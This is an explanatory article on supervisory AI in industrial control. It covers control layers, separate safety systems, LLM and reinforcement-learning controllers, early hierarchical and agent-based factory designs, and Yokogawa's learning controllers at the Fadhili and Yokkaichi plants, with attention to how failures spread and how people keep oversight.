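# Supervisory AI in Factories: How a Few AI Systems Direct Many, How Failures Spread, and How People Oversee Them

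## How factories are controlled in layers, and where AI now sits

Supervisory AI is artificial intelligence that directs other automated systems by giving them tasks, targets or permissions. In a factory, it may assign jobs to robots, set an oven's temperature, or choose which machine takes the next order. The robots, controllers and software agents that act on its instructions are its subordinate systems. Some factories and process plants (refineries, gas plants, chemical works) now use supervisory AI. This gives an old engineering problem a new form, in which a wrong instruction at the top can reach every system below it and the people on shift may not see where it came from.

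*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, divides automation into two kinds. An automaton follows predefined logic in a closed, predictable environment, while an autonomous system interprets its situation as it runs and adjusts its behaviour to reach an objective. Engineers can test an automaton against the situations they wrote it for, but they can't list every situation an autonomous system might face, so much depends on the equipment underneath it.

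### From the sensor to the order book

The smallest unit of factory control is the loop. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature of an oven. A controller compares the reading with a setpoint, or target value, and an actuator such as a valve or motor changes the process. Then the sensor measures again. Loops are often nested, with one supplying the setpoint for another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST. A person or system can therefore direct a loop by changing its setpoint, without operating the actuator directly.

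Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and distributed control systems (DCSs) run most control loops. A PLC is a rugged computer that runs a machine by fixed logic, such as starting the spindle if the guard is shut and the part is clamped. A DCS is the network of controllers and operator screens that runs a process plant. Inside a DCS, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to field controllers and requests data from them, and each field controller controls its own part of the process. According to NIST, this division reduces the damage a single fault can do to the whole system.

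Operators use screens to monitor the process, review its history and change setpoints. Where equipment is far apart, as on a pipeline, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers the readings into one control room. The layer above the control room is the manufacturing execution system (MES), which releases and tracks production orders on the shop floor. The top layer is enterprise resource planning (ERP), the business software for orders, stock and purchasing.

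Engineers usually describe these layers with ISA-95, a family of standards from the International Society of Automation (ISA). ISA dates the standards to the mid-1990s and based them on the Purdue Reference Model, which many plants also use to divide their networks into zones. The levels below follow the summary in *ISA-95* by the OPC Foundation, an industry body for machine-data standards.

| Level | What happens there | Typical systems | Typical time frame |
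|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The physical process: cutting, heating, mixing | Machines, vessels, conveyors | Set by the process |
| 1 | Measuring and moving things | Sensors, valves, motors | Set by the process |
| 2 | Automatic control | PLC, DCS | Under a second |
| 3 | Running production | MES, scheduling, quality, maintenance | Seconds to days |
| 4 | Business planning | ERP | Days to months |

The levels are less distinct in practice than in the table. ISA puts SCADA at level 3, next to the MES, while the trade magazine Control Global puts SCADA and operator screens at level 2, so a vendor that says its AI works "at the supervisory level" could mean either one. The meaning of "real time" also varies. According to the OPC Foundation, it means a few seconds after the event at level 3, but at level 4 it can mean a few hours after the end of the shift. The levels are still a convenient way to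 describe factory control, and in 2025 nine security agencies issued advice on AI for each one.

### One order down, one fault up

In this invented example, a factory receives an order for 100 steel brackets, which it makes in a machining cell resembling one that NIST describes. The ERP system checks the steel stock, confirms a delivery date and passes a production order to the MES. The MES picks a cell, attaches the right version of the machining program and releases the job for the morning shift. In the cell, a supervising computer coordinates a robot controller and a machine controller. The robot loads a blank. The PLC confirms that the guard is shut, closes the clamp and starts the spindle, and the cutter machines the blank. Each layer adds detail that the one above does not handle, so the ERP record includes the quantity and the Friday deadline but nothing about clamps.

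The coolant pump fails after bracket 62. The PLC detects the low pressure and stops the cut in a fraction of a second. An alarm appears on the operator's screen, and someone reaches the machine a minute later. The MES marks the machine as down, opens a maintenance job and moves the remaining 38 brackets to another cell or a later slot. At the end of the shift, the ERP system may show only that the delivery date is at risk, with no record of the pump failure.

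Every higher layer depends on the sensor's first report. Suppose the clamp sensor sticks at "closed" while the clamp is open. The PLC passes the signal upward, the MES keeps counting good parts, and no higher layer can observe the machine directly. This is a silent fault, in which a component reports success although the action did not happen. A supervisory AI that plans from such reports will treat the false information as true.

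### The safety system stands apart

A safety system is deliberately separate from this chain. It brings a machine or process to a safe state whatever the normal controls command. In a process plant, it typically has its own sensors, logic computer, and valves or breakers, and it acts when a measurement crosses a threshold that engineers set in advance.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, distinguishes trips from interlocks. A trip shuts equipment down once it has left its safe limits, while an interlock blocks a hazardous action before it starts, regardless of where the command comes from. For example, an interlock that prevents a burner from lighting while the furnace contains unburnt gas will block an ignition command from the PLC, an operator or a supervisory AI.

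The main control system could in principle do this job too, but then the failure that creates the danger might also remove the protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components that should back each other up. The HSE lists power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures among the things systems can share. Under its guidance, no one can claim a failure rate better than one in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running, for an ordinary control system that isn't classed as a safety system.

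NIST describes older safety systems as stand-alone, with no link to the rest of the controls, and some newer products as integrated packages that let the safety side pass information to the control side. The safety part must still meet the same standard, but anyone who puts an AI above such a package has to check what else the link can carry.

An AI can still do harm when the safety system beneath it is good. The safety system covers hazards that engineers foresaw, and it won't stop a plant from making 100 useless brackets. Poor control also means the safety system has to act more often, a point the HSE makes about control systems in general. Suppose the protection fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If the plant needs it once in ten years, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. If an aggressive optimiser runs the process so close to its limits that the plant needs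 the protection every year, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed.

### Advice, targets and commands

AI above these layers can have three degrees of authority. It can advise, for example by recommending 180 °C for the oven and leaving a person to decide whether to enter that value. It can set targets within limits, writing the setpoint itself to a controller that accepts only values between 170 and 190 °C. Or it can issue commands, such as starting the oven, stopping line 2, or sending the robot to bay 4.

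An AI that only advises barely counts as supervisory, since a person still gives the order. But an operator who has accepted every suggestion for a month has in practice handed that authority to the AI. Plants can also add an approval gate, which makes the AI system wait for a person's consent before it sets a target or issues a command.

The layer an AI sits in doesn't determine how much authority it has. An AI in the MES may issue commands, such as releasing or holding orders, while an AI beside the oven may only advise. The trade outlet TechTarget describes most industrial agents today as coordinators that work out which technician should go, which spare part the job needs, and when a person should review a recommendation. That overview relies on one vendor's product and one qualitative study, which is too little evidence to show how common the stronger degrees of authority are.

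### Which AI fits where

Optimisers have the longest history in process plants. An optimiser solves an explicit mathematical problem, such as finding the cheapest set of flows that meets the product specification. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a hierarchy in which a real-time optimiser chooses economic setpoints every few hours or days. A model predictive controller puts these setpoints into effect by forecasting how the plant will respond and choosing the next moves accordingly. Below it, simple PID controllers act within seconds, making corrections based on the size, persistence and trend of the error.

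Machine learning can supply the setpoints in this scheme or replace either of the two upper layers. One option is a reinforcement-learning controller, which learns its control rule by trial and error, often in a simulation first. After training, the rule can stay fixed, and a computer can evaluate it quickly enough for many control tasks. However, it is hard to show what the controller will do in states that did not occur in training.

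A large language model (LLM) agent works in a loop, reading the situation, choosing an action to carry out with software tools and reading the result. In Xia's design, software combines the task, the current state of the plant and some standing instructions into one text, then converts the model's answer into a structured command for other programs. This suits work where information arrives as text, such as shift notes, changed orders and maintenance histories, which is common at levels 3 and 4. An LLM agent that delegates to other agents is called an orchestrator.

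Researchers have also tried LLMs in lower layers of control. *From Detection to Action* (2026) covers uses ranging from an LLM that reads events from several levels of a production line and returns a schedule to one that chooses each fan or thermostat setting directly. Timing is a problem for direct control.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used LLM agents to control two small laboratory heaters at Imperial College London. The agents had to hold the average temperature steady while a fan cooled one heater. One agent proposed power levels, and others checked the proposal and sent it back if it looked wrong. On the real hardware, decisions took between 11 and 73 seconds, with an average of 34. In 34 seconds, a controller that recomputes its output ten times a second would do so about 340 times. Part of the delay arose because the heaters kept running while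 the agents deliberated, so the new readings no longer matched the plan and the checks triggered another round.

Vyas and Mercangöz report performance similar to a PID controller's in their abstract, but their measurements show larger errors. With GPT-3.5, the average error was about 35% larger than the PID controller's on the hardware and nearly three times as large in simulation, where the researchers paused the simulated heaters to give the model time to answer. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models may well control better. Uneven response time is harder to fix. NIST notes that some industrial systems need deterministic responses, meaning the answer has to arrive on time every time. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that LLM agents begin as non-critical advisers.

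In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey from the University of Wollongong, Du and Chan (2026) favour splitting the work between an LLM and a conventional controller. The LLM picks parameters such as setpoints, limits or operating modes every few seconds or minutes, and the controller uses the latest ones to run the fast loop. If a call to the LLM fails, the controller keeps the last values it received.

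They argue that this arrangement is safe because the LLM's errors have a bounded effect on the process. The LLM's value is θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ is the error, including hallucinations. If a change in θ shifts the controller's output by at most L times that change, the LLM's error disturbs the process by at most L × |δ|. If the loop is also input-to-state stable, bounded disturbances produce only bounded deviations, so the process stays within a band whose width grows with the LLM's error and the time between calls.

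The weak step is the bound on δ. Du and Chan assume that large errors are improbable, though they allow for a heavy tail, and they explicitly offer the argument as a template, not a theorem. They regard the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. A factory can partly remedy this with a simple hard limit. If the right oven temperature lies between 170 and 190 °C and the controller rejects everything outside that range, the error cannot exceed 20 degrees, whatever the model writes. But limits on single values don't catch harmful combinations of permitted values, and keeping the last value after a rejection works only while conditions stay the same.

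In Du and Chan's ordering, guarantees weaken as the LLM moves closer to the fast loop. They are strongest when the LLM never runs in the plant and only writes PLC code at the design stage, and conventional tools verify that code before any machine runs it.

A supervisor can also act too quickly. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) explains that stacked controllers need clearly separate time scales, and the slowest subsystem limits how quickly the coordinator above it can act. If a furnace takes ten minutes to settle, a supervisor that revises the target every two minutes keeps reacting before its last change has taken full effect.

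### How several agents share the work

When more than one AI agent sits above the controllers, designers have to decide how the agents relate. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) sorts these decisions into five groups: central or shared authority, the direction of information, fixed or changing roles, time scales, and communication paths. Moore is an independent researcher, his scheme is conceptual, and many of his industrial cases are prototypes, simulations or proposals from oilfields and power grids. The scheme provides a useful vocabulary, but his claims about which design performs best need other support.

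The most consequential choice is how to distribute authority. A central planner can use the whole order book to find a good overall schedule, but Moore warns that it is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. Agents that negotiate among themselves keep working if any one of them fails, but they may settle on a worse plan. The contract net, a protocol from 1980, combines the two approaches. A manager agent announces a job, the other agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to the best bidder. For the brackets, three machines might each offer a finishing time. A manager-operator design, in which a manager agent assigns tasks to operator agents, is more centralised.

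How fragile central control makes a factory depends on how soon the systems under it run out of usable instructions. If the central scheduler fails at ten o'clock and every cell already has its orders until noon, the factory has two hours to repair it.

Information can travel down as orders, up as reports, or sideways between machines. A planner that receives too few reports doesn't know enough about what the machines are doing, while too many reports make it a bottleneck. The paths can be fixed, with each machine reporting to one supervisor, or they can change as agents form and drop links. Fixed paths are easier to secure because engineers know which channels exist. Changing paths let work route around a broken link, but a diagram of the connections may be out of date within hours.

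Roles involve a similar trade-off. A scheduler that only schedules is easy to verify and explain, while agents that swap roles can cover for one another. Fixed roles suit a shop floor better, because an investigator may later have to reconstruct who ordered what. Moore's treatment of time scales largely restates the logic of ISA-95, with a scheduler that plans the day and machine agents that work by the minute. He adds the useful condition that news of an emergency must reach the scheduler fast enough to change the plan.

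Moore's taxonomy has no axis for how binding an instruction is. Two plants could match on all five axes even if the AI in one only makes recommendations and the AI in the other starts motors. The taxonomy also has no axis for human oversight, although Moore argues that people can supervise one top-level agent more easily than hundreds of devices. That is easier, but they then see only what that agent passes on.

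Three plainer questions cover those gaps for any plant with a supervisory AI. The first is who can command. This depends on which people and programs can write a setpoint, release an order or start a machine, and within what limits, rather than on the organisation chart.

What happens when the AI, the network, or a sensor fails, or when a subordinate system falsely reports success? A good answer includes the fallback, which is the simpler automatic or manual mode the plant returns to when a higher layer fails, and how long the plant can stay in that mode.

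Human oversight protects a factory, but operators make mistakes. The HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. Operators also have to stop the right systems, because switching off only the AI may leave the machines working towards the last targets it set, and cutting power to the whole plant may also shut down the emergency cooling.

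## Two early designs: a government research factory and a Mercedes-Benz engine plant

Engineers were debating how to organize control of automated factories long before language models were used in them. In the 1980s, the US National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988) built a research factory in which each controller received commands from only one controller above it. At the end of the 1990s, Mercedes-Benz installed a line in Stuttgart for cylinder heads, the metal blocks that close off the top of an engine. There, software representing the parts and machines negotiated how to divide the work, with no superior controller assigning it. Both factories ran on rules that programmers wrote by hand.

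### One superior for every controller

The Automated Manufacturing Research Facility (AMRF) in Gaithersburg, Maryland, made small batches of machined parts. *Automated Manufacturing Research Facility of the National Bureau of Standards* (Simpson, Hocken and Albus) describes a plant that could imitate many kinds of small machine shop, so that researchers could study measurement and the interfaces between machines.

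Its control system was a tree in which each module had one superior, as Albus, Barbera and colleagues (1983) describe in *Hierarchical Control for Robots in an Automated Factory*. The top module planned furthest ahead and passed goals to the level below, which broke them into sequences of smaller goals. Each level did this using sensor data, reports from the levels beneath it and predictions from models.

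*A Proposed Hierarchical Control Model for Automated Manufacturing Systems* (Jones and McLean, 1986) proposes five levels of control, and *Hierarchical Decision-Making in the Factory of the Future* (Jackson and Jones, 1987) describes the work of each. The facility level covers the front office, including part design and long-range schedules. The shop level groups orders into batches and assigns them to cells. A cell moves a batch of similar parts through its workstations, each of which typically has a robot, a machine tool, a storage buffer and a control computer. At the equipment level, a controller turns each workstation command into simple steps that the robot or machine manufacturer's own controller can carry out. Commands pass only between neighbouring levels, and status reports return the same way.

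The bureau built and tested only the lower part of this hierarchy, from the cell down, and the top two levels remained largely unimplemented. *A Control System for an Automated Manufacturing Research Facility* (Albus, Barbera and colleagues, 1984) reports three workstations in the first cell. The number later rose to six, but the shop controller never existed, according to NIST's *The Automated Manufacturing Research Facility*, a retrospective by James Albus.

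*The Vertical Machining Workstation Systems* (Jun, 1988) follows one part through a milling workstation. A robot cart delivers a tray of blanks, and the cell controller sends the command RECEIVE_TRAY. The workstation reports BUSY, looks up the tray's contents, locks the roller table so the cart can't take the tray away, and reports DONE. The cell controller then sends MACHINE_LOT, which identifies the part and the plan for cutting it. The workstation splits this job into five tasks: load the blank into the vise, cut one side, turn it over, cut the other side, and put it back on the tray. It splits loading into smaller steps, such as opening the vise, and sends these to the equipment one at a time, waiting for a report on each. After the last task, the workstation reports DONE, and the cell controller sends SHIP_TRAY to release the tray. Throughout this work, the cell controller receives only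 BUSY, DONE or ERROR from the workstation.

Before each step, a program checks the command against safety rules and a stored model of the workstation. It blocks the command if, for instance, the robot is about to put a part into a closed vise. The program keeps no history. It also depends on the model being right, so if the model wrongly lists the vise as open, the program allows the command.

An operator at the console could override the cell controller and switch the workstation to stand-alone mode, in which it ran on commands typed at the keyboard. This gave the lower levels of the hierarchy a fallback if the cell controller failed, as long as an operator was present.

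Each level also had its own planning horizon. Jones and Saleh (1990), in *The Cell as Part of a Manufacturing System*, cite a rule that a controller should plan ahead for more than ten times the interval between its updates, and the controller below it should plan ahead for one such interval. For example, a shop controller that revises its plan every twelve hours might plan a week ahead, and the cell controller below it would plan twelve hours ahead.

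The bureau's researchers also used the design outside the laboratory. They built a workstation with an AMRF-style controller for the Mare Island Naval Shipyard, to make 40 kinds of pipe connector for nuclear submarines. A typical connector took 17 hours with manual methods, and the workstation could make it in as little as 20 minutes. These are the builders' own figures. They compare automation with manual work, so they can't show that a hierarchy runs machines better than another arrangement would.

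### The case for having no superior

From the mid-1980s, Neil Duffie of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and other researchers objected to the strict chain of command. Jones, himself an AMRF researcher, and Saleh concede that most hierarchies have two weaknesses. First, the top level makes all the decisions, so lower controllers can hardly react when conditions change. Second, each controller exchanges data only with its superior and its subordinates, so a broken link cuts off everything below it. Because most controllers carry out one command at a time, part or all of the system can then soon lock up.

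Duffie's side proposed a heterarchy, a system of equals that decide together what to make, how and when. J. G. Maley's 1987 thesis at Purdue University, *Part flow orchestration in distributed manufacturing processing*, describes a factory of intelligent machines that serve intelligent workpieces, each making its own decisions. Engineers could then change one component without modifying the rest. *A Distributed Knowledge-Based Approach to Flexible Automation* (Shaw and Whinston, 1987) applied the contract net, a method of announcing jobs and taking competing bids, to flexible manufacturing. Computing was also getting cheaper, and *Heterarchical control of highly distributed manufacturing systems* (1996) links the idea's growing appeal to the spread of computers across the shop floor.

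The claims for the reliability of heterarchies were fairly modest. *Heterarchical control systems for production cells*, a case study from Eindhoven, calls hierarchies relatively sensitive to failures and heterarchies fault tolerant only "to some extent". *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control* says that heterarchies also lose the optimal workloads that a central planner can calculate and the clean central record of what happened. *Closed-loop real-time cooperative decision-making dynamics in heterarchical manufacturing systems* warns that the interactions between highly autonomous units are poorly understood and can be undependable without a master controller.

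Jones and Saleh thought better technology could fix the hierarchy's problems. If commands and data travel down the same cable, a break cuts off both, so the AMRF separated them. Commands still went from superior to subordinate, but any module could fetch data from anywhere. The AMRF's researchers had also begun work on letting each controller choose how to do its job, within start and finish times set by its superior. These changes address rigidity better than fragility. A workstation whose superior has failed can still read the database, but it gets no new orders unless a person steps in.

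They also pointed out that heterarchies had worked in laboratories but not yet in a real factory. That was a fair objection in 1990, but about ten years later one worked on the Mercedes-Benz line.

### How a cylinder head found its next machine

DaimlerChrysler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, installed the line at its Stuttgart-Untertürkheim plant as a bypass to an existing one. *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) describes a design in which three one-way conveyors run past each machine. The lowest leads into the machine, the middle one carries parts past it, and the top one carries them back. Switches connect the conveyors, so a part that can't get into its machine can circle until there is room. At least two machines can do each step, so if one breaks down, parts can go to another.

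Every workpiece, machine and switch has its own agent, in this case a small conventional program. The agents choose a part's next machine by auction:

1. When a part enters the line, and again whenever it leaves a machine, its agent sends the list of remaining operations to the machines further along the main direction of flow.
2. A machine's agent bids if the machine can do the first operation on the list and has room. The bid gives the number of parts already on the machine's account and the number of upcoming operations it can do in a row.
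3. The part's agent picks the machine with the fewest parts on its account. If two are level, the one that can do more operations wins. If no bids arrive, the agent asks again.

A machine's part count is P = P_in + P_out, where P_in is the number of parts that have chosen the machine and still need its work, and P_out is the number it has finished that don't yet have a next machine. The machine has room for another part only while P is below a fixed limit, P_max.

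Because the limit counts finished parts as well as waiting ones, the line can adjust to a bottleneck without a central unit to detect it. Suppose the limit is six and the machines downstream stop. Once a machine has two parts waiting and four finished ones stuck, it stops bidding, even though it could go on cutting. The machines before it fill up in the same way, until the loader at the start of the line feeds in only as many parts as the bottleneck can take. The limit is also meant to take effect before the conveyors jam, because a jam can go on reducing output long after someone has repaired the original fault.

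On its own, this rule could freeze the line. Suppose machines A and B are both full, a finished part at A can only go to B, and a finished part at B can only go back to A. Each machine then waits for the other forever. The designers therefore let full machines bid too, with a warning attached. A part ignores bids with warnings as long as it has any other choice. If no machine further along has bid and every remaining bid carries a warning, the part may move to a full machine and exceed its limit. In the example, the part at B moves back to A, which frees a place at B for the finished part at A.

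Bussmann and Schild prove that the line can't deadlock under these rules. Machines could block each other in a circle only if the main direction of flow also ran in a circle, which its definition rules out. A forced move shifts a part from one machine's account to another's, so the total stays the same. They also prove that overfilling is limited: if new parts can enter such a loop at only one machine, the sum of P across all its machines never exceeds the sum of P_max.

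Once a part has been assigned a machine, each switch along the way sends it by the direct route if that exit is free. Otherwise the part takes another route and its priority rises by one. Switches serve the part with the highest priority first, so that no part circulates indefinitely.

The auction relies on accurate bids. Bussmann and Schild considered dishonest bids unlikely because a single authority designs all the agents, but a faulty sensor could still produce false ones. A machine that reported cuts it had never made would clear its account faster than its neighbours, appear the least busy and win more parts. The design removes the central scheduler as a single point of failure, but an undetected fault could still do a lot of damage.

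### Near the optimum in simulation, five years in the plant

DaimlerChrysler first simulated the system with real product types, cycle times and breakdown patterns. In a typical run, 36 machines working for 63 hours produced 70.54 parts an hour, or 99.7% of the theoretical maximum of 70.73. The company's existing lines reached at most 75% of their theoretical output at the time, though comparing real lines with a simulated one is hardly fair. Bussmann and Schild also ran a harder test, with different products in batches of one. They call the performance satisfactory, but they couldn't calculate the optimum for that case.

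They report that performance tests at the plant confirmed the simulations, but give no figures. The company never built a second line, but it later moved this one to another site, added two machines and ran it for five years, until production of those cylinder heads ended.

### Holonic control: a coordinator that only advises

Holonic control is meant to keep a central planner without depending on it. The writer Arthur Koestler coined the word "holon" for something that is complete in itself and also part of a larger whole. A machine with its own controller is a holon, and so is the cell it belongs to.

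The best-known design is PROSA, which Hendrik Van Brussel and colleagues at the Catholic University of Leuven published in 1998. Its resource holons represent machines and other equipment, its product holons store the knowledge needed to make each type of part, and its order holons manage individual jobs until they are finished. These holons can arrange the work among themselves, as the agents did in Stuttgart. PROSA also includes staff holons, such as a central scheduler, whose advice the others can follow or ignore.

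Suppose the scheduler assigns order 12 to machine 3 at 10:15. The order and machine holons follow that plan while it remains workable. If machine 3 breaks down at 10:00, or the scheduler crashes, the holons work out the assignments among themselves and the factory keeps running. No person reviews the scheduler's advice before the machines act on it, so people have less control here than when an AI recommends an oven temperature to an operator.

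The arrangement deals well with a scheduler that stops working. Bad plans from a scheduler that is still running are harder to handle, because the machines may not have enough local information to recognise them.

Other researchers tried related compromises. Fletcher and Deen (2001), in *Fault-tolerant holonic manufacturing systems*, modelled a holonic factory meant to withstand failures of machines, control software and networks. *Intelligent agent based framework for manufacturing systems control* (2002) combined hierarchy and heterarchy in another holonic design. The choice between the two has returned with LLM agents, some of which work as peers without an orchestrator.

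### Why such systems spread slowly

At DaimlerChrysler, the main obstacle was the business case. The line's great advantage was flexibility, which pays off only if products change, but its elaborate conveyors cost money immediately. In practice, a line rarely makes more than two or three main variants at once, and gantry loaders, which carry parts to the machines along overhead rails, could handle that many. They brought similar productivity gains for less money, and nearly all the manufacturing systems the company installed afterwards used them.

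That is one carmaker's experience, and a factory with more varied products might decide differently. It's harder to tell how far worries about unpredictable behaviour held other companies back. Those worries don't explain DaimlerChrysler's decision well, since its line had worked for years.

According to Manufacturing Management's *Agent-based system drives Mercedes C Class production*, Mercedes-Benz also used an agent-based system, ProVis.Agent, to control and monitor its C-Class assembly lines and calculate how a disruption would affect output. The system then worked out what the person in the control room needed to do to meet the target, such as postponing a break, moving workers or changing the order of the cars.

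## Learning controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant

Several AI agents run the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese control-systems company that supplied them. They are reinforcement-learning controllers, not LLM agents, and they follow rules that software found by trial and error, unlike the control systems in the Gaithersburg and Stuttgart factories.

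### Washing the gas

Raw natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrosive. Both form acids in water, so engineers call them acid gases. A typical removal unit washes them out with amine, a mildly alkaline chemical dissolved in water. The natural gas rises through a column while the amine solution trickles down and binds the acid gases. The loaded solution then flows to a second column, where steam heats it until it releases the gases. Pumps return the cooled solution to the first column.

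Operators can clean the gas more thoroughly by circulating more solution or by heating it with more steam, but both use more energy. If they cut back too far, the gas fails its specification. The best settings also change with the incoming gas and the weather, since the solution usually returns warmer and absorbs less on a hot afternoon. Cautious operators therefore use more steam than the gas needs, as a margin. A controller that tracks conditions closely can save some of that extra steam.

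### How the agents learn

*PC-Gym* (2024), a set of test problems for process control, uses the standard reinforcement-learning scheme. A controller observes the state of the process and chooses an action. The process then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the control rule, or policy, to collect as much reward as possible over time.

The reward determines how the controller weighs one goal against another. Suppose engineers subtract one point for each percentage point by which a column's liquid level misses its target, and 0.1 points for each tonne of steam. A policy that misses by one percentage point and uses 20 tonnes scores −3. A policy that holds the level perfectly with 40 tonnes scores −4, so training favours the less accurate policy. If the penalty for steam is only 0.01 points a tonne, the scores become −1.2 and −0.4, and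 training favours the more accurate one. Anything the engineers leave out of the reward, such as wear on a valve, has no influence on training. The Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, and the institute's Takamitsu Matsubara calls the design of the reward the key to the method in a joint announcement by Yokogawa (2023) and its customer ENEOS Materials.

The algorithm is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), and each part of the name describes one of its methods. "Factorial" refers to how it copes with large numbers of possible actions. Ten valves with five positions each allow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. FKDPP, introduced in a 2018 conference paper, splits the policy into factors that each handle part of the action, so choosing each valve's position separately involves only 50 options. The drawback is that no single step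 compares all the combinations. "Kernel" refers to estimating how good an unfamiliar state is from similar states seen in training.

Dynamic policy programming makes the policy change gradually. In its general form, training maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [ rₜ − (1/η) log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The logarithm is zero if the new policy chooses an action as often as the old one did, and it grows as the new policy favours that action more. A small η makes change expensive. This keeps a few misleading trials from wiping out what earlier trials taught. However, the penalty applies only to changes in the policy during training, and doesn't limit how far the finished controller can open a valve.

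The published tests used a simulated plant for vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) presents a related method as a first step towards controlling real plants. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) reduces the need to tune the training settings and reports steady improvement even when those settings are poorly chosen. Hiroaki Kanokogi, a co-author of both papers, is a general manager at Yokogawa, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), so neither paper is an independent test of the product.

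FKDPP needs only about 30 training trials, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). That makes training quick, but even 30 trials would be too many on a live unit containing hydrogen sulphide.

### From simulator to plant

Yokogawa therefore built a simulator of the Fadhili plant and trained the agents in it. Its engineers then evaluated the agents' "reliability and validity", but the company hasn't published the tests or the pass mark. *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, largely follows the company's account but adds, without giving a source, that the engineers simulated a wide range of disturbances and checked whether the agents stayed stable and within operating limits.

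The companies introduced the agents in three phases. Each phase extended the optimisation to more sections, until the agents controlled the unit's core process.

The agents work through CENTUM VP, the Yokogawa distributed control system the plant already had. Yokogawa did this to keep the plant's existing safety functions in use beneath the agents.

How engineers build the simulator affects what the agents can learn from it. For an earlier project in Japan, Yokogawa modelled the plant from its design information. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) shows a different procedure for FKDPP, in which software generates the simulator from two years of process history using deep learning. That kind of simulator reproduces the plant as people have run it, so it is least reliable for settings that operators rarely tried. A controller optimizing for savings may well use those settings. Yokogawa hasn't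 said which kind of simulator it used at Fadhili.

### The savings, and the evaluation still to come

Yokogawa reports that the unit uses 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. It also reports a steadier process and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention, despite changes in ambient conditions. The company described these results as initial and said a detailed evaluation was under way. As of November 2026, neither Yokogawa nor Aramco appears to have published that evaluation.

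The savings are plausible for a unit that operators had run with generous margins, but the announcement contains too little detail to check them. Yokogawa gives no measurement period or baseline, so readers can't tell whether it compared periods with similar weather and gas. "Amine usage" could mean the amount the pumps circulate or the amount the plant buys to replace losses. Yokogawa also doesn't compare the results with those of a well-tuned conventional optimiser, which might have achieved part of the same savings.

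The claim about operators is even harder to interpret, because Yokogawa doesn't say how often people at Fadhili step in, or why. A 60% decrease could be a fall from five interventions a day to two, or from 100 to 40, which would still have operators correcting the AI more than once an hour.

### "Coordinated" agents with no known chain of command

Yokogawa calls the agents "coordinated" but doesn't explain how they coordinate. They could follow a higher-level agent, exchange information as equals, or respond only to one another's effects on the process after training together in one simulator.

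Published research includes examples of the first two arrangements. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Plantwide Control*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) put a neural network above conventional PID controllers and tested the combination in simulation. This is a hierarchy, but its lower layer contains no AI. *Local control is all you need* instead gives each region of a plant its own learned policy, and the policies coordinate by sharing their actions and passing messages. The researchers also tested this design in simulation, on a model of a vinyl acetate plant. No source connects either design with Fadhili or shows that any agent there ranks above the others.

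It isn't clear whether the agents are supervisory AI in the strict sense. Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes among AI that sets valves itself, AI that enters setpoints for existing controllers, and AI that suggests setpoints to people. The announcement about Fadhili refers to "direct" control, which suggests that the agents set valves, but it doesn't list what they can write to. If an agent enters setpoints, a conventional control loop smooths out disturbances between its decisions, but an agent that sets valves itself replaces that loop.

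Operators need these details when something goes wrong. Suppose one agent manages the washing column and another manages the steam, and an operator switches off the steam agent and takes over its work. If the column agent learned its policy alongside a partner that reacted within a minute, it may behave badly alongside a person who takes ten minutes. The operator would have to know whether to switch off both agents.

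### Thirty-five days at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa has published much more about the earlier project, at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR at the time and passed to ENEOS Materials in April 2022. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Rain, snow and sudden temperature changes disturbed the liquid level. Neither PID loops nor more advanced process control could manage the two key valves, so operators set them by hand.

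The two companies gave the AI authority in stages. After training it on a simulator, they compared its choices with past operating data, including data from periods with problems. They then ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. At this stage the operators typed the AI's valve settings into the DCS themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story with interviews from the plant. The AI set the valves directly only after these steps, for 35 days from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

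Typing in the AI's values by hand tested how the real column would respond to them, which the old data couldn't do. If an operator opened a valve to 40% when the AI would have chosen 55%, there is no record of how the column would have responded to 55%. After seeing the column respond to one of the AI's values, the person typing them in could still refuse the next.

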